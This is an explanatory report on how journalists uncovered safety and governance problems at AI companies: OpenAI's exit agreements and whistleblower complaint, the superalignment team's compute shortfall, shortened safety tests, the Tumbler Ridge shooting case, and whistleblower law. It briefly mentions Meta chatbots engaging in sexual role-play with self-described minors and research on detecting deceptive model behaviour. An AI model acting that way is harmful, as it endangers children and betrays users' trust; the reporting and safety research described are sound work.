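By the evening of May 22, OpenAI had gone beyond Altman's apology, telling Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now, and that the language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

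OpenAI then wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and saying it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. CNBC saw one of these memos, and Slashdot's *OpenAI releases former employees from controversial exit agreements* quoted CNBC's report.

Some recipients wondered how much this was worth. Barnes noted that her original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, but OpenAI had sent her an informal email. Other former employees received a message that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than canceling it. Piper added in her second report that OpenAI had not yet promised to let everyone take part in share sales regardless of what they had signed or said. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price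 "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change.

It was also hard to tell who had received the letters. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* listed more than 500 people who might have signed an agreement, only five of whom had publicly reported their release. The post raised particular concern about those who had gone on to work in AI policy or safety evaluation. It invited anyone free of the agreement to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. This might not work if people thought they had to keep the agreement itself secret. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 said the email released him from the promise not to criticize the company, but he thought he still could not reveal that the promise had existed. He asked OpenAI for permission, and it agreed.

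Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" the release was wide. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all later told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others had since told her the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the release email, apart from people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not always get the email, but could obtain a release by asking.

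Piper's evidence is better than the count of five, because most people have little reason to announce on a forum that a former employer has emailed them. It is still incomplete, because people who talk to reporters may differ from those who don't, and anyone still under the agreement would have taken a risk by contacting her. The exception for mutual agreements also mattered, since it covered Sutskever and, Piper thought, probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI.

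The release did not let anyone share confidential information. On June 4, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details. Barnes considered confidentiality a bigger obstacle to criticism than the non-disparagement clause, which matters mainly when someone wants to comment on facts that are already public.

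### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July the story moved from what employees could tell the public to what they could tell the government. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC in June. The Post had obtained a seven-page letter about the complaint from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

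- required staff to give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards
- required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities
- made no exception in the non-disparagement clauses for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

They argued that these terms broke federal whistleblower law and asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. A company spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied, "Our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures." She added that OpenAI had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

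The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC spokesperson said the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, according to The Star's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 to ask whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities since the start of 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. He asked for answers within two weeks.

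As of December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. The SEC can investigate and close a case without telling the public, so its silence does not mean that it cleared the company. The equity threat is documented and OpenAI has admitted it, but the claim that the agreements were illegal remains an allegation.

### Anthropic's agreements

At the end of June 2024, about two weeks before the Post's report, a similar claim about Anthropic surfaced on the online forum LessWrong rather than in a newspaper. Oliver Habryka, who helps run it, wrote that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement and keep it secret. He did not accuse the company of threatening employees' vested equity.

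McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, gave the company's answer in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He said that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. The company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June 1. He wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

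Habryka objected that the agreements he knew about were clear, because they explicitly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022, confirmed that his had been explicit. McCandlish then wrote, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." Anthropic released Nanda from his agreement entirely, and he said he did not think the company had acted that badly.

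Anthropic's practice seems to have been milder than OpenAI's. Someone who turns down a severance agreement usually gives up a few weeks' or months' pay that they have not yet earned, which is much easier than giving up several years' equity. At least one other former employee said that Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement. But in both cases, the secrecy kept outsiders from knowing which former employees were free to speak. Anthropic began removing the terms ten days after the second Vox report. McCandlish did not say that the reporting had prompted the change, though that is a likely explanation.

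### Who paid for the story

Kokotajlo took the largest known risk. He probably kept his equity, because OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign. The people who gave Piper documents risked losing their equity and being sued for unlimited damages, and most are still anonymous. Speaking out can cost people money even if the company doesn't threaten them. Markov told Goldman that anything that lowered the value of OpenAI's equity could substantially affect his finances.

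The work mainly required Piper to spend time and risk being wrong about a company then valued at about $80 billion. She went through hundreds of pages, and when she found that all three signatures on the incorporation documents were Altman's, she messaged her boss on a Sunday night. After the reports appeared, she posted her phone number on LessWrong so that anyone OpenAI had not released could contact her.

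Vox paid the salaries of the reporter and a colleague who helped prepare the documents, and it accepted the legal risk of publishing them. The employees who served as sources provided a large subsidy by handing over documents that no reporter could have forced OpenAI to release. Under the rule that Dyck and colleagues used to count corporate frauds, the credit for the discovery would go to these employees, not the media.

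Readers did not have to pay for the story, and the former employees who gained most from it did not need to read it, because OpenAI's emails also went to people who had never opened the article. Suppose that 500 former employees each held $1 million in equity, and that each had a 1% chance of losing it under the old terms. Removing that risk would be worth $5 million to them in total, before counting any benefit to the public from what they could now say. Vox had no way to charge them for it.

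## What else has reporting shown about safety work and disputes inside AI companies?

When OpenAI created its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Four days after Vox's first report on the exit agreements, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount before its two leaders quit.

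### The promised computing power

About half a dozen people who knew the team's work spoke to Kahn anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. They told him that the team got far less than 20% in the company's quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

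Leike had already said publicly when he resigned that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Kahn reported how large the shortfall was and how managers had kept the team short. His sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined a failed attempt to remove Altman, but another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sources who had coordinated their story would probably have agreed on this too, so the disagreement makes their shared claim about the 20% a little more believable.

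The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%, and suggested several possible readings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading of the promise | What OpenAI owed in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20 units |
| 5% a year for four years | 5 units |
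| 1% or 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 1 or 2 units |

In an April 2026 New Yorker article, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Mowshowitz quoted the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the promised 20%, because OpenAI kept buying chips after July 2023. If its total had doubled from 100 units to 200, the team would have received two to four units. That is too little if OpenAI owed the team all 20 promised units or a yearly share of five, but enough if it planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. Managers were probably not saving the chips for later. OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, and The New Yorker also reported that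 Murati had told Leike to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for profitable work. An employee who posts as roon defended the company more broadly after the New Yorker article appeared, writing that its alignment team still exists and is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". If he is right, OpenAI may now spend heavily on this research, but that does not mean it kept its promise to the earlier team.

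### Departures and closed teams

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of its superalignment team that it was moving them to other jobs. Goldman (2024) noted Bloomberg's report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its wider research. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, a cofounder. OpenAI later closed its AGI-readiness team, which had studied how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI no longer mentions safety among its most significant activities in its tax filing.

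Departures are easy for reporters to confirm, since people often announce them, but they are weak evidence that safety work got worse. AI researchers also leave for better pay or to start companies. Leike and Kokotajlo gave their reasons for leaving, but most of their colleagues who left did not, and until May 2024 the exit agreements discouraged them from explaining.

Safety work can continue after a company closes the team that did it. According to roon, "specific teams dissolving usually has more to do with people than functions". He said his colleagues were looking for deceptive behavior in models and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before answering, much as the superalignment team had done. Mowshowitz accepted that this work was worthwhile but objected that it mostly improves current models and would not be enough to control a system far more intelligent than people.

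The New Yorker's reporters also asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on "existential safety", meaning the prevention of human extinction. A company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Many readers took the quote as proof that OpenAI had abandoned the subject. Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic of the company, pointed out that "existential safety" is not a standard term, though he thought the representative should have understood it.

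### Shorter safety tests

In May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism by promising "rigorous testing". They wanted to put more effort into testing the models OpenAI was developing and less into theories about how to control future ones. Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for those tests.

Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, a newer model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current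 tester called the change "reckless".

The Financial Times showed the decline in testing time by comparing the extremes, six months and a few days. Shorter tests can still be good, since automation can cut months of testing to a few days and a model that closely resembles its predecessor may need less checking. But the newspaper's sources also said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, which faster methods would not explain.

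The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Microsoft had let people in India use an early ChatGPT model before the mandatory safety review was complete. Altman had briefed OpenAI's board for many hours without mentioning it, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it only when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time. Mowshowitz treated the passage as confirmation of a story already in circulation, but the article added a named witness. The episode also shows that a review process is not enough if nobody tells the directors when the company's partner skips it.

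### The firing of Sam Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it gave the public little explanation beyond saying he had not been "consistently candid". Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and several of the directors who had voted against him left the board. An independent investigation followed but produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. For more than two years, people in the industry speculated about what Sutskever had seen that made him turn against Altman.

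Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz tried to answer this in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said he had worked on the story for a year and a half, and that they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents about a close colleague of Altman's. They also spoke repeatedly to Altman.

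Much of their evidence came from two sets of papers. The first was about 70 pages that Sutskever assembled for the board in 2023, including messages from the company's internal chat system. He was so worried about Altman finding out that he sent them as disappearing messages. One memo opens with a list of what Sutskever considered Altman's patterns of behavior, starting with "Lying". The second set was notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he left in 2020 and cofounded Anthropic. He wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

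Neither set contains one decisive piece of evidence. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said there was "not one smoking gun" but many small incidents that persuaded Sutskever and others not to trust Altman with such a powerful technology. Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people, for example, and allegedly misled colleagues about safety requirements more than once. The lack of a single act of misconduct to announce may help explain why the board's statement was so vague.

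Amodei's notes record similar complaints from years before Sutskever's memos. In 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei's main demand was to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter. The clause required OpenAI to stop competing with any rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence safely, and to help that rival instead. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with such a rival. He told the reporters that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed".

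Altman disputes some of the article and says he doesn't remember other parts of it:

| Claim | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Altman denied that the Microsoft provision existed until Amodei read it aloud | Amodei's account | Altman does not remember this |
| He accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup, then denied having said so | Amodei's notes and a person briefed on the exchange | Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior" |
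| He secretly agreed to resign as chief executive if Sutskever and Brockman both wanted it | All three confirmed that a pact existed | Altman disputes the description and says he took the job only because others asked him to |
| OpenAI recorded a director's vote against its new for-profit structure as an abstention | Notes from the time | OpenAI supplied minutes that show an abstention and says several employees remember one |

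OpenAI's reply about the vote is the strongest because it comes with a document, the minutes, although the company allegedly falsified them. The director, Holden Karnofsky, is Amodei's brother-in-law, so he was not a neutral party. Failing to remember the conversation about the Microsoft provision is not the same as denying it, but the claim still rests mainly on the word of Amodei, who now runs a competitor.

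That rivalry is a reason to be cautious about the article's main sources. Amodei and Sutskever both later started their own AI companies, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted. But Amodei wrote his notes while he still worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever compiled his memos when he was its chief scientist, so neither was yet competing with Altman for customers. Farrow also told WNYC that Altman's opponents were pushing damaging claims about his private life, and that months of checking had turned up no evidence for them. The stories the reporters printed are more credible because they were willing to reject others that would have hurt Altman.

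The article also contains evidence that has little to do with Altman's character. Several people and documents from the time describe a proposal to get governments to fund OpenAI by playing them off against each other, known inside the company as the "countries plan". Executives discussed it with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. OpenAI says it was only one of many ideas, and Brockman says he wasn't serious. Page Hedley, then an adviser at the company, thought the threat of losing staff had mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war.

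News reports had covered the outline of the dispute over Altman before 2026. Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report* (2025) described the journalist Karen Hao's reporting on doubts that Sutskever and Murati had expressed about Altman. About two years after Altman's firing, Sutskever's deposition about it became public. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, it revealed that Anthropic had initially shown "excitement" about merging with OpenAI while Altman was out. Farrow and Marantz added details from the memos and notes and got Altman to respond to specific incidents.

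Mowshowitz thought the article was mostly fair but said it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. Farrow judged Altman less harshly than some of his sources did. He told WNYC that he did not see Altman as Machiavellian, and that Altman had talked about being a people pleaser and about changing over time. Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive in December 2026.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

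On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had considered reporting her to the police in June 2025.

Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs that she might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned her account, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the messages had not met the company's standard for reporting to police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

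The Journal's account of the debate came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed the central facts, that it had considered going to the police and had chosen not to. OpenAI had said publicly before the shooting that it might pass threats against other people to the police, as heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reported, but outsiders could not see how the company applied that policy to a particular person.

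The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked in June 2025. OpenAI said it has to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. If OpenAI reported all 10,000, police would investigate 999 harmless people for every attacker. If employees could narrow the list to 100 accounts that included five of the attackers, the ratio would fall to 19 to one. The employees who wanted to report this account believed it was one of the few that stood out.

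Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the killings. The police had already visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI might have added little to what they knew, or it might have led them to take the case more seriously.

#### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives two weeks after the shooting. In a letter two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI would report the account if it were discovered today. Its reviewers no longer needed a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before they could contact the police.

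The Journal's story cannot have caused that change, which O'Leary dated to several months before her letter, and so before the shooting. In its newer commitments, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, work with the government on its reporting criteria, and get better at catching banned users who open new accounts. The killer had opened a second account after being banned, and OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public. O'Leary attributed the new steps to the meeting with ministers and to what OpenAI had learned since the killings, but the Journal's report probably added to the pressure.

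Osman (2026) reported that in March Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the police. The following month, Altman apologized in a letter to the town's local newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". A few days later, OpenAI explained the looser criteria to the public in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

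#### The argument over who decided

Victims' families sued in April, and OpenAI responded that it had a "zero tolerance" policy toward people who use its tools to help commit violence, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Further lawsuits later in the year went beyond the Journal's reporting, alleging that executives responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, had overruled a recommendation by the safety team. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quoted Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who accused a lawyer in the case of making "false claims" about people who had not been involved.

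British Columbia's government sued in September and also alleged that reviewers had recommended contacting the police. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, noted that no court had tested the claims. The Journal reported more narrowly that some employees had urged the company's leaders to act, which is not the same as a formal recommendation from the team. It did not say which leaders had refused.

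The province had asked OpenAI for the chat records, and the company had refused. In October, OpenAI also went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In November, it asked the American judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chats sealed, arguing that the First Amendment should protect conversations with AI as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

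Meanwhile, the magazine Mother Jones had published two articles describing some of the conversations. Its reporter, Mark Follman, had no power to demand records, but he learned from unnamed sources what OpenAI had refused to give a government. His work may also have affected the court case. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that most of the chats, but not those about weapons and explosives, must become public on December 8. One of her reasons was that media coverage had already revealed many of them, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Once the chats are released, anyone can check the magazine's account against them.

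### Why so many of these stories are about OpenAI

These cases all concern OpenAI. It may treat safety worse than its competitors do, but reporters have also had better opportunities to find out what happens there.

OpenAI's internal fights produced sources who were willing to talk and had documents to share. Most signers of the June 2024 open letter about confidentiality came from OpenAI. Lawsuits then forced the release of more evidence, including Sutskever's deposition. A company whose founders get along could be just as careless but leave reporters with much less evidence.

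Kahn could also ask whether OpenAI's superalignment team had received the 20% of compute it was promised, because OpenAI had published the number. Reporters can't check a general statement that a company takes safety seriously in the same way, which gives executives a reason to stay vague.

Company size also matters. If ChatGPT had ten times as many users as a rival chatbot, OpenAI would expect about ten times as many dangerous users, even if both companies had the same rules. Reporters also favor well-known companies, as they did in the corporate fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied.

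Some of the difference is probably real. OpenAI's exit agreements were harsher than Anthropic's, and this is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare the same practice at two companies. The companies may differ less on testing. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and those firms presumably felt the same pressure. Farrow told WNYC there was a fair argument that AI companies were in "something of a race to the bottom" on safety.

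To settle the question, someone would have to measure the same thing at every company, such as how many days outside testers get with each new model. Reporters needed eight sources to establish this for OpenAI alone. This would be even harder at a Chinese developer, where an employee who talks to a foreign journalist risks trouble with the state as well as the company.

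## How does inside information reach reporters, and what stays hidden?

Employees supplied most of what reporters learned about OpenAI's exit agreements and its safety work. Reporters can also use court records, official filings and their own tests of public products. These sources put fewer people's jobs at risk, but they reveal less about decisions a company wants to keep private.

### Talking to staff

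Current employees know what a company is doing now, but they also have the most to lose by talking about it. The safest facts for them to leak are ones that many colleagues also know. In June 2024, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, reported a figure that Altman had given his staff. When a number announced to 1,000 people at a company meeting appears in the news, any of them could be the source, whereas a leaked memo about a failed safety test that went to five people leaves only five suspects. Fear of discovery therefore favors leaks about revenue over those about problems that only a few people know.

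Former employees have no job to lose, but they may still hold equity and usually owe the company a duty of confidentiality. Their knowledge also goes out of date, so they can't say whether the company has fixed a problem since they left.

Reporters check what staff tell them by asking how each person knows it and by looking for others who learned it separately. Two employees who heard the same rumor from the same manager count as one source. The best confirmation often comes from the company, as when OpenAI admitted it had considered reporting the Tumbler Ridge killer to the police.

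### Leaked and public documents

A leaked document is harder to dismiss than someone's memory, but easier to trace to its source. A company's systems may record who opened a file, and managers can give each recipient slightly different wording so that a published quotation identifies the leaker. Reporters sometimes protect a source by describing a document instead of printing it, which leaves readers unable to check it.

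A reporter can check whether a document is genuine by comparing copies from people who don't know each other, matching its dates and signatures to known events, and asking the company. After Vox published OpenAI's incorporation papers, people argued about what Altman had known, not whether the papers were real. A genuine document can still mislead if it is an early draft or a few pages from a long file.

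Court records cost reporters little because litigants and taxpayers have already paid for them. Witnesses testify under oath and risk prosecution if they lie. Sutskever might never have publicly described the merger talks with Anthropic if a lawsuit had not forced him to answer questions. Reporters can easily confirm that a court filing is authentic, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations. In most American states, a reporter who accurately summarizes a filing has a defense against libel even if the allegations are false, so a filing is legally safer to report than an anonymous tip. But court records cover only the matters people sue over, and companies can settle or ask a judge to seal the evidence.

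A company pays the lawyers and accountants who prepare its regulatory filings, and the law punishes it if the filings mislead investors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) pointed out that if Anthropic went public, its correspondence with the SEC would also be released, including its reasons for counting revenue as it does. A reporter can check a filing against earlier ones and ask an accountant to explain it.

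Other reports to government stay secret. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

### Testing the product

Reporters don't need a source to test a chatbot. The news organization pays for their time, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots and found that some would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. Meta said the tests were too contrived to reflect normal use, a common objection to this kind of reporting.

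A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and the company can change it overnight. A careful reporter therefore saves whole conversations, records the date and the model's version, and repeats the test. Even then, rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations about some subject. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* conversations is:

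1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of getting the dangerous advice at least once is just under 10% after 100 conversations and reaches 95% after about 3,000. Yet if a million people ask about the subject each day, 1,000 of them get that advice.

### Why most insiders say nothing

Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Even someone with no equity has reason to worry, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and all of them may be unwilling to hire an engineer known for talking to reporters.

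The best figures on what happens to whistleblowers come from other industries. In the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of named employee whistleblowers reported losing their jobs or having their duties changed, and many said they would not do it again. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower avoided identifying themselves.

The study had only 26 employee cases, so the 82% probably describes fewer than 20 people. The figure also relies on what the employees alleged, and some of their employers would have given other reasons. But the study could include only people who spoke up. Employees who expected the worst punishment may have stayed quiet, in which case the figure understates the danger.

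Large rewards seem to persuade some insiders to come forward. An American who sues over fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, and the successful whistleblowers in the study collected $46.7 million on average. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Someone who tells a newspaper that an AI company skipped a safety test gets no such payment.

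It is also hard to tell when a company has punished somebody for speaking up. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such cases, and that remaining employees take this as a warning. Even if OpenAI's explanation is true, colleagues who can't confirm it have reason to be careful.

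### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to the authorities, not to the press. Boeing fired two auditors who had talked to the Seattle Post-Intelligencer about the company's financial controls. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled in their case that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud, did not cover leaks to the media. The ruling binds federal judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

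Anthropic's employees gained the act's protection when the company went public, but only for reporting suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. This may not change much, since Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection affected who exposed fraud.

Newer rules deal with AI more directly:

| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Does it cover the press? |
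|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force in California since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | Federal regulators, the Justice Department, Congress and supervisors | No |
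| EU whistleblower directive of 2019 | Workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Their employer and public authorities | Yes, under certain conditions |

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group of people it protects. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected lawbreaking, but mainly when it is reported to authorities or supervisors.

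SB 53 also covers few subjects. The employee must believe that the company has violated the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who objected when OpenAI decided not to call the police about the person who later murdered eight people in Tumbler Ridge would probably not have qualified for protection.

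Senator Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial danger to public safety, even when the company has broken no law, and companies could not remove that protection by contract. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged lawmakers to strengthen the proposals.

The EU directive protects a worker who goes public if the authorities have not acted on an earlier report within the time allowed, usually three months. It also applies if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or if the authorities seem likely to ignore a report or expose the worker to retaliation. These conditions are more generous than those in American law, but the worker still needs reasonable grounds to think the company is breaking EU law, and the directive does little for an employee in San Francisco.

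Reporters' privilege, the right of journalists to refuse to name their sources, is another partial protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the First Amendment does not excuse a reporter from testifying before a grand jury, and Congress has never passed a law to change this. California's constitution prevents judges from holding journalists in contempt for protecting a source. When Apple tried to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to websites, a California appeals court decided in 2006 that the websites' writers counted as journalists under this rule. A company can still search its own email and fire the person it suspects.

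### Leaks that serve the source

People who leak often have something to gain. A competitor may reveal a rival's failed test but not its own, an investor may leak to make a company look more valuable before selling a stake, and a former colleague may want revenge. Dyck and colleagues observed that short sellers have a strong incentive to spread bad news about a company but none to identify themselves as the source. Yet short sellers exposed 14% of the frauds that outsiders detected, so a selfish source can still be right. Reporters mainly have to find out what the source has left out.

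Reporters can find it hard to get a company's finances right. In September 2026, Axios and many other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion. In October, Mills (2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

The $20 billion difference came from sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays a provider $100 for an AI service and the provider keeps $20, the AI company can record the sale in two ways:

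- It can count $100 as revenue and the provider's $20 as an expense. Anthropic uses this gross method.
- It can count only the $80 it receives. OpenAI uses this net method for some sales.

Both methods leave the company with $80. An accounting professor told Axios that neither is necessarily wrong, and that the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI's investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so the $70 billion included the partners' share.

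The method changes which company seems to be ahead. In early September, Axios reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue would exceed $65 billion, and that net accounting would reduce it by 6% to 10%. The OpenAI figures are from later that month, so the comparison is rough:

| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | About $70 billion | More than $65 billion |
| Net | About $50 billion | About $59–61 billion |

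The error also made OpenAI appear to be growing much faster than it was. Axios had put OpenAI's revenue at just over $40 billion at the start of September, so a reader who then saw $70 billion might have thought sales had jumped by three-quarters in a month. It is still unclear why the gross method adds 40% to OpenAI's revenue when the net method takes no more than 10% off Anthropic's. Cloud providers may sell a larger share of OpenAI's services or keep more of the price, but outsiders can't check this without the contracts.

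Nobody has shown that OpenAI or its investors meant to mislead the press. Mills' sources described the higher figure as an attempt at a fair comparison. Hürriyet Daily News was more critical, writing in *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* that OpenAI was bringing in less "than investors had been led to believe". Whatever the intent, the higher figure made OpenAI look better while investors were comparing it with a rival about to sell shares.

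The September reports all drew on information given to investors, so they were not independent of each other. The Financial Times found the lower figure in documents OpenAI had shared with its financial backers. A cautious outlet tells readers when it is only repeating a claim. In March, Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) attributed an earlier figure to a single unnamed person and said the agency could not verify it.

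The press corrected the revenue figure within weeks, probably because many investors had the documents and a financial reason to care. A mistaken report about a safety test could go uncorrected for much longer, since only a few employees might know the truth and their company might forbid them to discuss it.

### What reporters rarely see

The fewer people who know about a problem, the less likely it is to reach a reporter. Suppose each employee who knows has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks is 63%. If five people know, the chance is 5%, and if nobody at the company has noticed the problem, it is zero.

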